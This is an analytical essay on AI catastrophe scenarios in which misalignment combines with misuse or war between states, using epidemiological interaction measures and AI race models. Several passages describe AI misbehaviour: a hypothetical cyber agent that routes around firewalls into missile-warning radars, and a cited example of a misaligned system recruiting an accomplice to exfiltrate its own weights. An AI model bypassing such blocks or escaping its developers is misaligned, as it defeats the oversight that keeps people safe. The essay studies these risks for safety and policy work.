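# AI catastrophe scenarios that combine misalignment with misuse or conflict

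## What counts as a combined scenario

Researchers usually divide catastrophic AI risk by cause. Some study AI systems that pursue goals nobody gave them, some study people who use AI to do serious harm, and some study war and rivalry between the states that build AI. In a combined scenario, the catastrophe requires two or more of these causes to interact.

In a hypothetical combined scenario, two nuclear-armed states are in a naval standoff. One state's cyber command has built an AI agent, a system that plans and uses tools to carry out a series of actions with little human direction, to map the other's military supply networks. Testing is due to last another four months, but the command deploys the agent immediately because it believes its rival is about to deploy a similar one. The agent behaves as intended in nearly all conditions, but when a firewall blocks it, it sometimes goes through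 neighbouring systems instead. One of these carries data from the rival's missile-warning radars. The rival's officers detect the intrusion at the height of the standoff, mistake it for the start of a nuclear attack and advise their government to launch first. The resulting war is so destructive that the survivors never regain control over their future.

The night would have ended differently if any one element had been different. Without the fault, the agent would have stayed inside the supply networks. We assume that four more months of tests would have exposed the fault. In a quiet year, the officers would have reported a break-in, engineers would have cleaned the network, and diplomats would have exchanged protests.

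### The basic terms

A catastrophe, in the strict sense, is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to steer its own future. Any lesser disaster is a shock, however many people it kills. Definitions in the literature vary. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses a lower threshold for catastrophe of several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global order. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, set the threshold at roughly a tenth of the world's population and reserve the word "existential" for losses from which humanity never recovers, which is close to the strict sense. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three endpoints: extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilization, and a permanent disempowerment that could occur without any acute disaster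 and alongside material prosperity.

The severity threshold matters a good deal for combinations. One attack might kill millions, but as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, an argument for extinction must also explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would fail among populations scattered over the globe. Extinction requires more barriers to fail, which leaves more room for a second cause to bring one of them down.

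Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals or uses means that its developers and operators did not intend. The cyber agent is partly misaligned, meaning that it behaves as intended in most but not all conditions and could not cause a catastrophe unaided. Misuse means that people deliberately use an AI system to do serious harm. Conflict covers war, armed crisis and hostile rivalry between states. Misalignment, misuse and conflict are each a route, or causal path, to catastrophe.

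*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines misalignment and misuse more narrowly. It calls a system misaligned only when the system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. If an agent entered a radar network without understanding the consequences, the paper would class that as a mistake. It also limits misuse to harm the developer did not want, so the term does not cover a military agent that harms exactly the people its developer meant it to harm.

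### How taxonomies keep the routes apart

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the risks into four categories by type of cause. Malicious use is intentional. The AI race is structural, because competition pushes states and companies to deploy unsafe systems or cede control to them, although this serves nobody's interest. Organizational risks are accidents that arise from the complexity of AI systems and of the institutions developing them. Rogue AIs are a risk internal to the technology, in which systems escape control as they become more intelligent than people.

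Later surveys tend to keep misuse and misalignment as categories and group much of the rest under a heading such as "systemic". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, does this. Conflict between states has no consistent place in these schemes, as can be seen by comparing the report with Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* and the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026).

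| Taxonomy | Misuse | Misalignment | Conflict between states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Malicious use | Rogue AIs | Within the AI race |
| Shah and colleagues | Misuse | Misalignment | No area of its own; nearest is structural risk, which the paper leaves out of scope |
| Bengio and colleagues | Malicious use | Malfunctions, chiefly as loss of control | No category; strategic pressure appears as an influence on deployment |
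| Grey and Segerie | Misuse, including autonomous weapons | Misalignment | Race dynamics, as a "risk amplifier" |
| Martin | The whole subject | Excluded | War, as a form of misuse |
| World Internet Conference | Misuse and criminal risks | Catastrophic and existential risks | Military settings out of scope |

Chin compared many such schemes and calls their coverage and categories fairly subjective. This subjectivity matters because some schemes don't allow a scenario to belong to more than one category. Martin sorts outcomes with a series of questions, the first of which is whether the catastrophe came about without a takeover by an adversarial, unaligned AI. If a takeover succeeded only because two states were at war, the sorting stops at this question and the war is never considered.

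### The removal test

A scenario is combined if at least two routes contribute to the catastrophe and removing either one, with everything else unchanged, would prevent it. Lawyers reason in the same way when they ask whether an injury would have happened but for the defendant's act.

Two rules keep the test from classifying too many scenarios as combined. First, it applies only to routes, not to every necessary condition. The imagined war also needed electricity and a navy, but those are not routes. Haste counts as part of the rivalry that produced it, so the cyber case has three ingredients but only two routes, misalignment and conflict. Second, removing a route means replacing it with a specific alternative. Without misalignment, the cyber command still has an equally capable agent, but one that follows its orders. If removing misalignment meant removing the agent, the test would attribute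 everything the agent does to misalignment.

Shah and colleagues give an example of a true combination, in which a misaligned system recruits a malicious actor to help it copy its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) out of its developer's computers. If the copy then causes a catastrophe, and the system had no other way out, both the misalignment and the accomplice were necessary, because an aligned system would not have looked for an accomplice and the misaligned one could not have escaped without one.

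Suppose two states stumble into a nuclear war over a border incident in the same month that a misaligned AI research assistant falsifies results at a drug company. This is not a combined scenario, because each event would have happened without the other.

Dangers with a common cause are easier to mistake for a combined scenario. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that many social factors plausibly move the risk of an AI takeover and the risk of catastrophic misuse in the same direction, such as the reckless development encouraged by a race between firms or states. A developer under such pressure might cut back on both security and alignment testing. Thieves might then steal its model and use it in an attack, or its operators might lose control of the model. The loss of control would be just as likely without the thieves. Neither danger depends on the other, but an observer might well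 conclude that one contributes to the other because they will tend to appear in the same years. However, if hostile states drive the race, and the loss of control would not have happened without it, then conflict and misalignment do form a combined scenario.

The test is known to fail in one case, when either cause would have been enough alone. For example, if an engineered plague and a misaligned system were each about to end human control, removing only one would not prevent that outcome, so the test would count neither as a cause.

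### Strict combination, amplification and sequence

In a strict combination, both routes are necessary for the catastrophe, while in an amplification one route suffices and the other makes the catastrophe likelier or worse. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a borderline case in which an arms race fills arsenals with AI-powered weapons, making a subsequent loss of control over AI "more deadly, potentially existential". This is an amplification if the loss of control would have been catastrophic without those weapons, and a strict combination if the weapons were needed to make it catastrophic. The classification therefore depends on where an author sets the threshold for catastrophe, which is a good reason to set it before classifying scenarios.

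A scenario that looks like pure misalignment can also involve misuse or conflict. Bengio and colleagues name three factors that must all be present for people to lose control of AI systems: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that offers the opportunity. The propensity can come from misuse, as when a malicious person instructs a system to undermine control. Conflict can create the opportunity if strategic pressure from a hostile state leads a deployer to grant a system wide permissions or cut back on safeguards. A scenario listed under malfunctions in the taxonomy may therefore be a combined scenario, depending on where each factor came from.

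The test seldom gives a clear yes or no outside fictional scenarios, because nobody can rerun history without the crisis. Analysts can at best estimate how much the probability of catastrophe falls when one route is removed, and whether the joint risk exceeds the sum of the separate effects. Statisticians call the difference between the two the interaction.

Combinations also differ in their timing. In the cyber case, the failures have to coincide, because the same intrusion a year earlier would have been a nuisance. In a sequence, one failure makes the next possible, and the two need not overlap. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a corporate race in which a company cuts its spending on information security, one of its systems leaks, and someone with malicious intent gets hold of it. The race could be over long before the attack. They also describe a loop in which a careless research team,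 under competitive pressure, mistakes general advances in capability for progress in safety. Models then improve faster, competition intensifies, and there is even less time to learn how to control them. In a loop, the result of the removal test depends on when the race ends. Ending it at the start might prevent the loss of control, but ending it after the powerful model exists might not.

A second route can enter a sequence at almost any point. For disaster-driven cases, Sienicki and Sienicki describe a chain that runs from a hazardous process through real-world effects and large-scale spread to the failure of intervention, a civilization-scale disaster, the failure of recovery and finally the existential outcome. Misuse might start such a chain, and a war might disable the people who would otherwise have interrupted it. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that every step needs its own argument,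 and that evidence for one step does not carry over to the whole chain. Anyone who proposes a combined scenario therefore has to argue for each step of each route, and also for the link between the routes.

### What the taxonomies say about links

Most of these works acknowledge that their categories overlap. Bengio and colleagues call theirs neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive, and the World Internet Conference report describes risks that accumulate, interact and amplify each other. Grey and Segerie go furthest, expecting most real AI risks to be combinations. They cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented risks, many of which did not fit a single category, and consider these connections one reason that isolated safety measures are often not enough. Their appendix includes *AI 2027*, a scenario that combines rivalry and misalignment, but their main text discusses misuse, misalignment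 and systemic risk one at a time.

Researchers have analysed the links between risks much less than the individual risks. Hendrycks and colleagues devote about a page to the links, after nearly forty on the four categories. They give examples, including the leaked system and the arms race, but do not ask which ingredients are necessary, how probable each step is, or whether a link might ever reduce risk. Shah and colleagues give one example, the system with an accomplice. They expect defences against each component to remain the main remedy and leave defences specific to combinations to future work. Chin observes that the literature often neglects second-order effects, such as political breakdown after mass unemployment, and offers a framework that can include them. But Chin's own profile of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk specifies a single agent, a linear path and first-order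 effects, so it leaves out the possibility of a war or a misaligned system along the way.

This neglect has a reasonable defence. A strict combination fails if any ingredient is missing, so a developer who fixes the cyber agent prevents the war without knowing anything about naval standoffs. A catalogue sorted by remedy, which is what Shah and colleagues set out to provide, can therefore protect against combinations it never describes. The weak point is that nobody may be motivated to make the fix. A testing team that finds the agent making a rare detour into neighbouring networks may rate it as minor, because in peacetime it is minor, and the diplomats managing the standoff have no reason to ask about it. Specialists who assess misalignment will miss the cyber case if they assume a calm world. If they already allow for crises, their estimate includes the case, and a separate entry for combined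 scenarios would count it twice.

Links between misalignment, misuse and conflict could make total risk larger or smaller than separate assessments suggest. They raise the total when dangers that are tolerable alone add up to a catastrophe. But each added condition makes a specific scenario less likely, and a shock from one route may frighten governments into guarding against another. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that pathways interact but warn against collapsing them into one universal risk equation, so the effect on total risk has to be judged link by link. Adding together specialists' estimates for misalignment, misuse and conflict could understate the total, or it could count some of the same disasters twice.

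## When combined risk exceeds the sum of separate risks

Probability theory seems to rule out a total risk larger than the sum of its parts. The chance that at least one of two events A and B happens is P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B). The last term cannot be negative, so the chance never exceeds P(A) + P(B). This limit, called the union bound, holds for any number of events, whether or not they are independent.

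Let A be any catastrophe to which misalignment contributes, and B any catastrophe to which conflict contributes. The nuclear war that the cyber agent sets off counts as both, so P(A) and P(B) each include it. Under these definitions, the claim that combinations push the total risk above P(A) + P(B) is false.

Epidemiologists know this double counting well. *On the Evolution of Concepts of Causal and Preventive Interdependence in Epidemiology* (Pearce and Greenland, 2022) gives an illustrative count of lung cancers among 1,000 people over ten years. The count is 1 if nobody smokes or works with asbestos, 5 if everyone only works with asbestos, 10 if everyone only smokes, and 35 if everyone does both. In the last group, removing smoking would prevent 30 cases and removing asbestos would prevent 25. These add up to 55, more than the 35 cases in the group, because 21 of the cancers needed both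 exposures and are included in both figures.

If researchers had studied each exposure only in people free of the other, they would have attributed 9 cases to smoking, 4 to asbestos and 1 to the background, and predicted 14 cases in the doubly exposed group instead of 35. The claim that combined risk can exceed the sum of separate risks depends on measuring the separate risks this way, with each specialist assessing one route while the others are absent.

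### The interaction contrast

The standard measure of the excess compares four risks. In the notation below, the first digit after r is 1 if the first condition is present and 0 if it is absent, and the second digit does the same for the second condition. The interaction contrast is then

IC = r11 − r10 − r01 + r00

If the first condition is the deployment of partly misaligned systems and the second is conflict, then r11 is the risk of catastrophe when both hold, r10 is the risk with misaligned systems in peacetime, r01 is the risk in a conflict where AI systems behave as intended, and r00 is the background risk with neither. The expression r11 − r10 − r01 + r00 adds r00 because r10 and r01 both include the background risk, so subtracting them removes it twice.

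VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, apply the formula to lung cancer data. The risk was 0.11% with neither exposure, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.50% with both, which gives a contrast of 2.99 percentage points. They call a positive contrast super-additive and a negative one sub-additive.

No comparable data exist for AI catastrophes, so this example uses invented numbers only to show the arithmetic. The risk over some fixed period is 1% with neither condition, 3% with partly misaligned systems deployed, 4% with conflict, and 20% with both. The contrast is 20 − 3 − 4 + 1, or 14 percentage points. Rearranged as (r11 − r01) − (r10 − r00), it is the difference between the risk that misaligned systems add during a conflict (16 points) and the risk they add in peacetime (2 points).

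Together the two conditions raise the risk by 19 percentage points, from 1% to 20%, and the interaction accounts for 14 of those points, or 74% of the joint effect. The same calculation for the lung cancer data gives 68%. *Attributing Effects to Interactions* (VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2014) starts from the same contrast.

### Total risk in the invented example

The contrast describes what happens if both conditions hold, so its effect on total risk also depends on how often they do. Suppose the probability that partly misaligned systems are in use is 0.5, the probability of conflict is 0.2, and the two are independent. Both conditions then hold with probability 0.10. Multiplying the risk in each of the four situations by the probability of that situation and adding the results gives a total risk of 4.0%. The last two columns of the table instead assume, as explained below, that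 the conditions coincide more often.

| Situation | Risk of catastrophe | Probability, independent | Contribution to total | Probability, correlated | Contribution to total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither condition | 1% | 0.40 | 0.40 points | 0.45 | 0.45 points |
| Misaligned systems only | 3% | 0.40 | 1.20 points | 0.35 | 1.05 points |
| Conflict only | 4% | 0.10 | 0.40 points | 0.05 | 0.20 points |
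| Both conditions | 20% | 0.10 | 2.00 points | 0.15 | 3.00 points |
| Total | | 1.00 | 4.0% | 1.00 | 4.7% |

If the two conditions did not interact, their separate effects would add 2 and 3 points to the 1% background risk, so the risk with both present would be 6% and the total risk would be 2.6%. The interaction adds 1.4 points to the total, which is the 14-point contrast multiplied by the 0.10 probability that both conditions hold.

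Two specialists could each be right about their own subject and still mislead anyone who adds up their estimates. If each assumes the other condition is absent, the misalignment specialist reports an effect of 2 percentage points with probability 0.5, which contributes 1.0 point. The conflict specialist reports an effect of 3 points with probability 0.2, which contributes 0.6. Adding these to the background risk of 1.0% gives 2.6%, but the true risk is 4.0%.

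Now suppose each estimate measures how far total risk would fall if its condition were removed from the world as it is. Without misaligned systems, the total would drop from 4.0% to 1.6%, a fall of 2.4 points. Without conflict, it would drop to 2.0%, a fall of 2.0 points. Adding these two effects to the 1.0% background risk gives 5.4%, which is too high by the same 1.4 points because it counts the interaction twice, whereas the first sum left it out. A reader who sees only two headline figures cannot tell which error would result from adding them, so estimates of AI risk need to include their assumptions about the other routes.

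### Correlation and interaction

When the overall probability of each condition is fixed, a stronger tendency for the two to occur together raises total risk only if they also interact. In the last two columns of the table, the probability of both conditions rises from 0.10 to 0.15, while the overall probabilities of misaligned systems and of conflict stay at 0.5 and 0.2. Total risk rises from 4.0% to 4.7%. If the risk with both conditions were the 6% expected without interaction, total risk would be 2.6% in both columns.

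The reason becomes visible when the total is written out:

Total = r00 + P(M) × (r10 − r00) + P(C) × (r01 − r00) + P(M and C) × IC

Here P(M) and P(C) are the probabilities of misaligned systems and of conflict. The probability that both occur together appears only in the last term, where it is multiplied by the contrast. If the contrast is zero, this overlap doesn't affect the total risk, because each additional year with both problems is matched by an additional year with neither. If the contrast is negative, correlation lowers the total risk. For example, if the risk with both conditions were only 2%, the contrast would be −4 points, and raising the overlap from 0.10 to 0.15 would lower the total from 2.2% to 2.0%.

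Holding the overall probabilities fixed is a strong assumption, and several links that researchers have proposed would violate it. Grey and Segerie expect systemic pressures to encourage rushed deployment and misuse to corrupt the training of models, while Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI-enabled cyberattacks could make war more likely. In each case, one condition makes the other more likely. Suppose conflict raises the probability of misaligned systems from its peacetime level of 0.5 to 0.75. The probability of having both is again 0.15, but the overall probability of misaligned systems rises to 0.55. The total risk is 4.8% with the interaction and 2.7% without it. Haste therefore does some harm even when the effects only add up, though nearly all of the increase in this example still comes through the interaction.

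A common cause can also produce a misleading contrast. VanderWeele and Knol imagine a drug that works better in people with a certain hair colour. Hair colour may be only a marker for a gene that changes the drug's effect, in which case dyeing a patient's hair would not make the drug work better. The same could be true of conflict. If reckless governments both start wars and ignore warnings about their AI systems, risk will be highest in years with both conflict and misaligned systems, and an observer will calculate a large contrast. Ending the war while leaving the government in place might then reduce risk much less than the contrast suggests. The contrast describes cause and effect only if the four risks come from situations that are alike except for the two conditions. The removal test likewise holds everything else unchanged.

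### Additive and independent baselines

The contrast measures departures from a baseline in which separate effects add up. A second baseline treats the two conditions as independent causes, each with its own chance of producing the catastrophe. Its formula is easiest to follow in terms of escaping. In the invented example the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.99 with neither condition, 0.97 with misaligned systems and 0.96 with conflict. Misaligned systems therefore multiply the chance of escape by 0.97/0.99 and conflict multiplies it by 0.96/0.99. If the causes are independent, both factors apply, and the expected joint risk is

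r11 = 1 − (1 − r10)(1 − r01)/(1 − r00)

This gives 5.94%, compared with 6% on the additive baseline. The small difference arises because simple addition counts twice the futures in which each condition would have led to catastrophe on its own.

Bliss proposed the idea in 1939 to predict how many animals would die from two poisons that do not affect each other's action. *An Introduction to Terminology and Methodology of Chemical Synergy* describes the original case as an organism in which different compounds cause different vital systems to fail. Bliss's formula had no background term. The version that includes a background term follows from an index that Lee (2013) built from survival chances in *Assessing Causal Mechanistic Interactions*.

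The two baselines nearly coincide for small risks, but for large ones they can give interactions of opposite sign. Suppose the risk is 0% with neither condition, 40% with only the first, 50% with only the second, and 75% with both. The joint risk is then 15 points below the additive baseline of 90%, but 5 points above the 70% that independent causes would produce. *Assessing the Effect of Mycotoxin Combinations* reports similar conflicts in toxicology, where studies that applied several models to mixtures of fungal toxins reached different conclusions about interaction depending on the model.

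The length of the period matters for the same reason. Lee objects that all four risks approach 100% if the period is long enough, so the additive contrast shrinks to zero and hides a real synergy. The contrast can even turn negative before it reaches zero. If the invented figures are annual risks and the conditions persist for fifty years, the cumulative risks become 39% with neither condition, 78% with misaligned systems, 87% with conflict and almost 100% with both. The contrast falls from 14 points to about −26, although the two conditions interact in the same way each year. The independent baseline predicts 95% over the fifty years, which is still below the joint risk. An estimate "by 2100" and an estimate for a single crisis could therefore seem inconsistent about whether two routes reinforce each other, even when they describe the same process.

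Lee points out that independence is a strong assumption. Different causal paths to a disease probably share some of their unknown factors, so people prone to one are often prone to the other. Paths to an AI catastrophe might share factors too. For example, a slow government could fail both to stop a misaligned system and to end a war.

Much published work in medicine uses a third baseline, in which relative risks multiply. In the invented example, misaligned systems triple the background risk and conflict quadruples it, so this baseline predicts 12%. The 20% joint risk is above all three baselines. A joint risk of 10% would have been above the additive baseline but below the multiplicative one, as in the lung cancer data. Smoking multiplied lung cancer risk by 8.6 and asbestos by 6.1, but both together multiplied it by 40.9, which is only 0.78 times the product of the separate ratios. VanderWeele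 and Knol observe that if two exposures both have an effect, they must interact on at least one scale, so it is not very informative to state only that two risks interact. The additive scale is the most useful for catastrophes, because it can be used to estimate how many the combination adds and how many an intervention could prevent. Over short periods with modest risks, using the independent baseline instead of the additive one will seldom change the answer. For risks in the tens of percent, it is worth calculating both.

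### AND gates, OR gates and the sign of the interaction

Safety engineers analyse combinations with fault trees, diagrams that trace an unwanted event back to the failures that could produce it. These failures are connected by gates. An AND gate passes a failure upward only if all its inputs have failed, and an OR gate does so if any has. If the inputs are independent, the probability at an AND gate is the product of the input probabilities. At an OR gate it is one minus the product of the probabilities that each input does not fail, and by the union bound it never exceeds the sum of the input probabilities. The method came into wider use after accidents. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the nuclear industry took up probabilistic risk assessment after Three Mile Island in 1979. NASA itself had been put off by an early calculation that gave an unacceptably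 low chance of mission success, and returned to such methods only after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

A fault tree for the naval standoff would have nuclear war at the top. An OR gate below it would connect the different ways the war could start, such as a radar malfunction. One of its branches would be an AND gate joining the agent's intrusion into the radar network with a crisis tense enough for officers to misread the intrusion. The AND gate raises the contrast, and the OR gate lowers it. For a pure AND gate with two inputs, the four risks are 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the contrast is 1. For a pure OR gate, they are 0, 1, 1 and 1, and the contrast is −1.

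Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, describe disease in a similar way. A sufficient cause is a set of component causes that together guarantee the disease, but would not if any one were missing. Most diseases have several sufficient causes. In a fault tree, an AND gate would join the components within each set, and an OR gate would join the sets. On this model, the 21 cancers that needed both exposures in Pearce and Greenland's example come from sets that contain both asbestos and smoking.

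For AI catastrophe, possible futures can take the place of a cohort of patients. In the invented example, 20 out of 100 futures in which both conditions hold end in catastrophe. The simplest division assigns 1 of the 20 to the background, 2 to misaligned systems and 3 to conflict. The other 14 are the combined scenarios, which require both conditions. This division assumes that neither condition ever prevents a catastrophe, and that there are no futures in which each condition would have been enough without the other.

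If the second assumption fails, the contrast equals the number of futures in which catastrophe requires both conditions minus the number in which either alone would be enough. The contrast can therefore be zero even when some catastrophes require both. Pearce and Greenland show this with two people, one who falls ill after either exposure and one who falls ill only after both. Each exposure alone makes one person ill and the two together make both people ill, so the effects add up exactly even though the second person's illness required the combination. The overdetermined case that defeats the removal test, in which a plague and a misaligned system are each about to end human control, is among the futures subtracted.

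Positive contrasts arise in two main ways. One condition may supply something that the other lacks. The cyber agent can break into a radar network but cannot launch missiles, and the crisis provides officers who are ready to recommend a launch. Or one condition may disable a defence against the other. Suppose that the people who monitor AI systems miss about 2 dangerous actions in 100 in peacetime, and about 16 in 100 once a war has drawn away their staff and cut their communications. If each missed action led to catastrophe, these rates would roughly produce the 2-point and 16-point effects of the invented example. The failures may happen years apart. Pearce and Greenland mention a person who smokes from age 18 to 20, works with asbestos from 45 to 65, and develops a cancer that needed both exposures. A war could likewise destroy a monitoring agency years before anyone deploys the system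 that the agency would have caught.

Weakened defences are easy to overlook in a fault tree because the usual calculation gives each input a fixed probability. In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault Tree Handbook*, Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) warn that a system changes when one of its parts fails. They treat an aircraft that has lost one of its four engines as a new system that needs its own analysis, because it lands quite differently. The safeguards of an AI developer in a country at war might also need a new analysis, because their peacetime failure rates may no longer apply.

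A negative contrast can arise without any protection, because either condition alone would have been enough to cause the harm. VanderWeele and Knol (2011) proved in *Remarks on Antagonism* that a negative contrast always implies at least one of three kinds of case: those where either factor alone produces the outcome, those where one factor produces it only when the other is absent, and those where the two factors act together to prevent it. Only the last two would count as protective in the ordinary sense. When two dangers are present at once, the first catastrophe may also destroy what the second would have destroyed.

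*Misalignment or misuse?* suggests a possible case of blocking. Alignment may make catastrophic misuse easier, presumably because a system that reliably follows instructions is a better tool for a malicious user than one that pursues its own goals. If so, misalignment would reduce the harm that misuse can do, and the contrast between the two could be negative. The paper treats this tradeoff as a contingent social fact, not a matter of definition, so the contrast's sign may depend on who has access to the system and what safeguards it has. The contrast could be positive where a misaligned system benefits from a malicious user's help.

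### Three or more conditions

Misuse can be added to the example as a third condition. Each r now has three digits, and the three-way term is

r111 − r110 − r101 − r011 + r100 + r010 + r001 − r000

The formula takes the two-way contrast with the third condition present and subtracts the same contrast with it absent. In another invented example, misuse alone carries a risk of 3%, misuse with misaligned systems 8%, misuse with conflict 7%, and all three conditions together 35%, while the other figures stay as before. The contrast between misaligned systems and conflict is still 14 points without misuse. With misuse it is 35 − 8 − 7 + 3, or 23 points, so the three-way term is 9 points. *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors*, which extends additive interaction beyond two factors, also requires that no factor be protective. An analyst who expects a misuse scare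 to make governments more careful would have to redefine the misuse condition before using such a measure.

Checking conditions only in pairs can miss a risk that requires three. Suppose a catastrophe can happen only if an AI system is misaligned, a malicious user releases it, and a war prevents people from shutting it down. No single condition or pair carries any risk, so each pairwise interaction is zero when the third condition is absent. If all three together carry a 10% risk, the three-way interaction accounts for all of it.

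Each condition an analyst adds doubles the number of possible situations. Five conditions produce 32 situations and 26 possible interaction terms, of which only 10 involve pairs. Nobody could estimate all of these for events that have never happened. An analyst can still first draw the AND gates, which mark where several conditions must hold together, and then look for combinations whose conditions are already present.

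## How rivalry speeds the deployment of partly misaligned systems

Haste is the most familiar link between conflict and misalignment. The invented example above assumed that conflict makes partly misaligned systems more likely to be in use. Researchers use models of AI races to try to explain why it would.

Each developer expects to gain a lot by being first or lose a lot by being second. Safety work takes time, so a developer that shortens it gets ahead. Its rivals see or expect this and shorten theirs too. Eventually one of them deploys a system with a flaw that longer testing would have caught, as the cyber command did when it gave up its last four months of tests. This can happen even if no developer is reckless and all of them would prefer that everyone test thoroughly, because a developer that did so alone would fall behind.

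The time needed for safety may also grow. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) point out that computing power keeps making it cheaper to have an AI agent carry out a task, while checking the result still takes human time. They expect that as agents take on longer tasks, deploying unverified systems will become rational for a firm, because the firm keeps the gains while much of the risk falls on others.

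A purely commercial race can have the same effects, but under the removal test, the result counts as a combination of conflict and misalignment only if rivalry between states caused the haste.

### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this mechanism, and most later work builds on it. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ with all values equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds. The losers' precautions make no difference, because the race ends once the first AI exists.

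A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The range of capabilities, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is 10, capabilities differ by up to ten points and a team gains only one by abandoning all precautions, so doing this will seldom change the result. If μ is 0.5, skipping precautions matters more than skill.

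Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own choice alone. Take two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Both choose safety s, so each wins half the time. Now one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so it gains εse/μ. However, in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/2. The gain and the cost balance when se/μ = 1/2, which gives

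s = μ/(2e)

or total safety if μ is at least 2e.

For μ = 1.5 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.75 and the probability of disaster is 25%. If both teams start at total safety, each has an expected payoff of 0.5. One team can improve on this by lowering its safety to 0.90, which raises its chance of winning to about 56% and its expected payoff to 0.51. The other team's best reply is 0.84, the first team's best reply to that is 0.80, and the cuts get smaller until both reach 0.75. Each team then has an expected payoff of 0.375, which is less than the 0.5 it had when both were at total safety.

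If enmity fell from 1 to 0.75 in this example, both teams would choose total safety and the risk would be zero. All the risk in the model comes from the race, because a team that doesn't mind losing has no reason to cut precautions. The model probably overestimates how much less enmity between rivals would reduce the risk, since real developers also miss flaws when they have no competitors.

### More teams and better information

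With n teams, the equilibrium level of safety becomes s = μ/(en), so each additional team lowers safety. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, however many rivals it has. But the cut only does damage if the team wins, which happens less often with more rivals, so the expected harm from the team's own cut falls. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a similar result from a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which splitting an industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

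The risk teams take also depends on what they know about each other's capability. A weak team that knows only its own capability takes more risk to compensate. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead, Δ, over the second team. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to choose a safety level just below s − Δ, which would also be its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The leader can therefore choose any safety level up to Δ/e without provoking a challenge. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.9 ahead can choose a safety level of 0.9, but one that is 0.1 ahead is limited to 0.1, which makes the probability of disaster 90%.

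The table gives the probability of disaster, averaged over all possible capabilities, using the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with μ = 1.5 and e = 1.

| Number of teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.0% | 50.0% | 51.9% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 62.5% | 63.0% |
| 5 | 70.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |

Ignorance lowers the risk because close races are the most dangerous, and a team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, can't tell whether the race is close. But when enmity (e) is low and capability matters little (low μ), public information can be safer than private. More teams can also lower the risk if each knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, because the winner is then unlikely to be a weak team that takes chances. With e = 0.5 and μ = 6, for example, the probability of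 disaster is about 2.1% for two teams and 0.5% for five.

Knowing who is ahead can raise the risk when AI developers have not agreed to slow down, but once they have agreed, they need to know who is complying, so secrecy does not reliably make development safer. Models in which teams choose only once leave out this need, because the teams never find out whether a rival kept its word. In a model by Fudenberg and Koh that *Prizes, Shared Hazard* summarizes, two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to sustain a slower pace. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes a gap between what a firm has built and what it has released, so rivals learn about internal capabilities only after a delay.

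### Changing the budget, the prize or the penalty

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that divide their spending between safety, which lowers the probability of disaster, and performance, which makes them more competitive. They then vary the price of computing power and calculate the equilibria numerically. Subsidizing a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its rivals often improves safety, but subsidizing one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious can often do harm. The Armstrong model suggests a reason. If the subsidy helps a slightly safer follower narrow the leader's lead, the leader has less room for precautions, and this loss may outweigh the benefit of the follower's greater caution.

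A smaller prize for winning can also make the race safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge to the Armstrong model under which the winner donates a share of its profits to good causes. Because losers value some of those causes too, the gap between winning and losing shrinks, and the teams behave as if enmity were lower. Suppose e = 1, the winner gives away half, and the teams consider the donation 40% as bad as a disaster. Effective enmity is then 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, which lowers the probability of disaster from 52% to 36% in the two-team example with public capabilities. Firms could sign such a pledge fairly easily, but governments that fear military domination would find it much harder to divide the prize.

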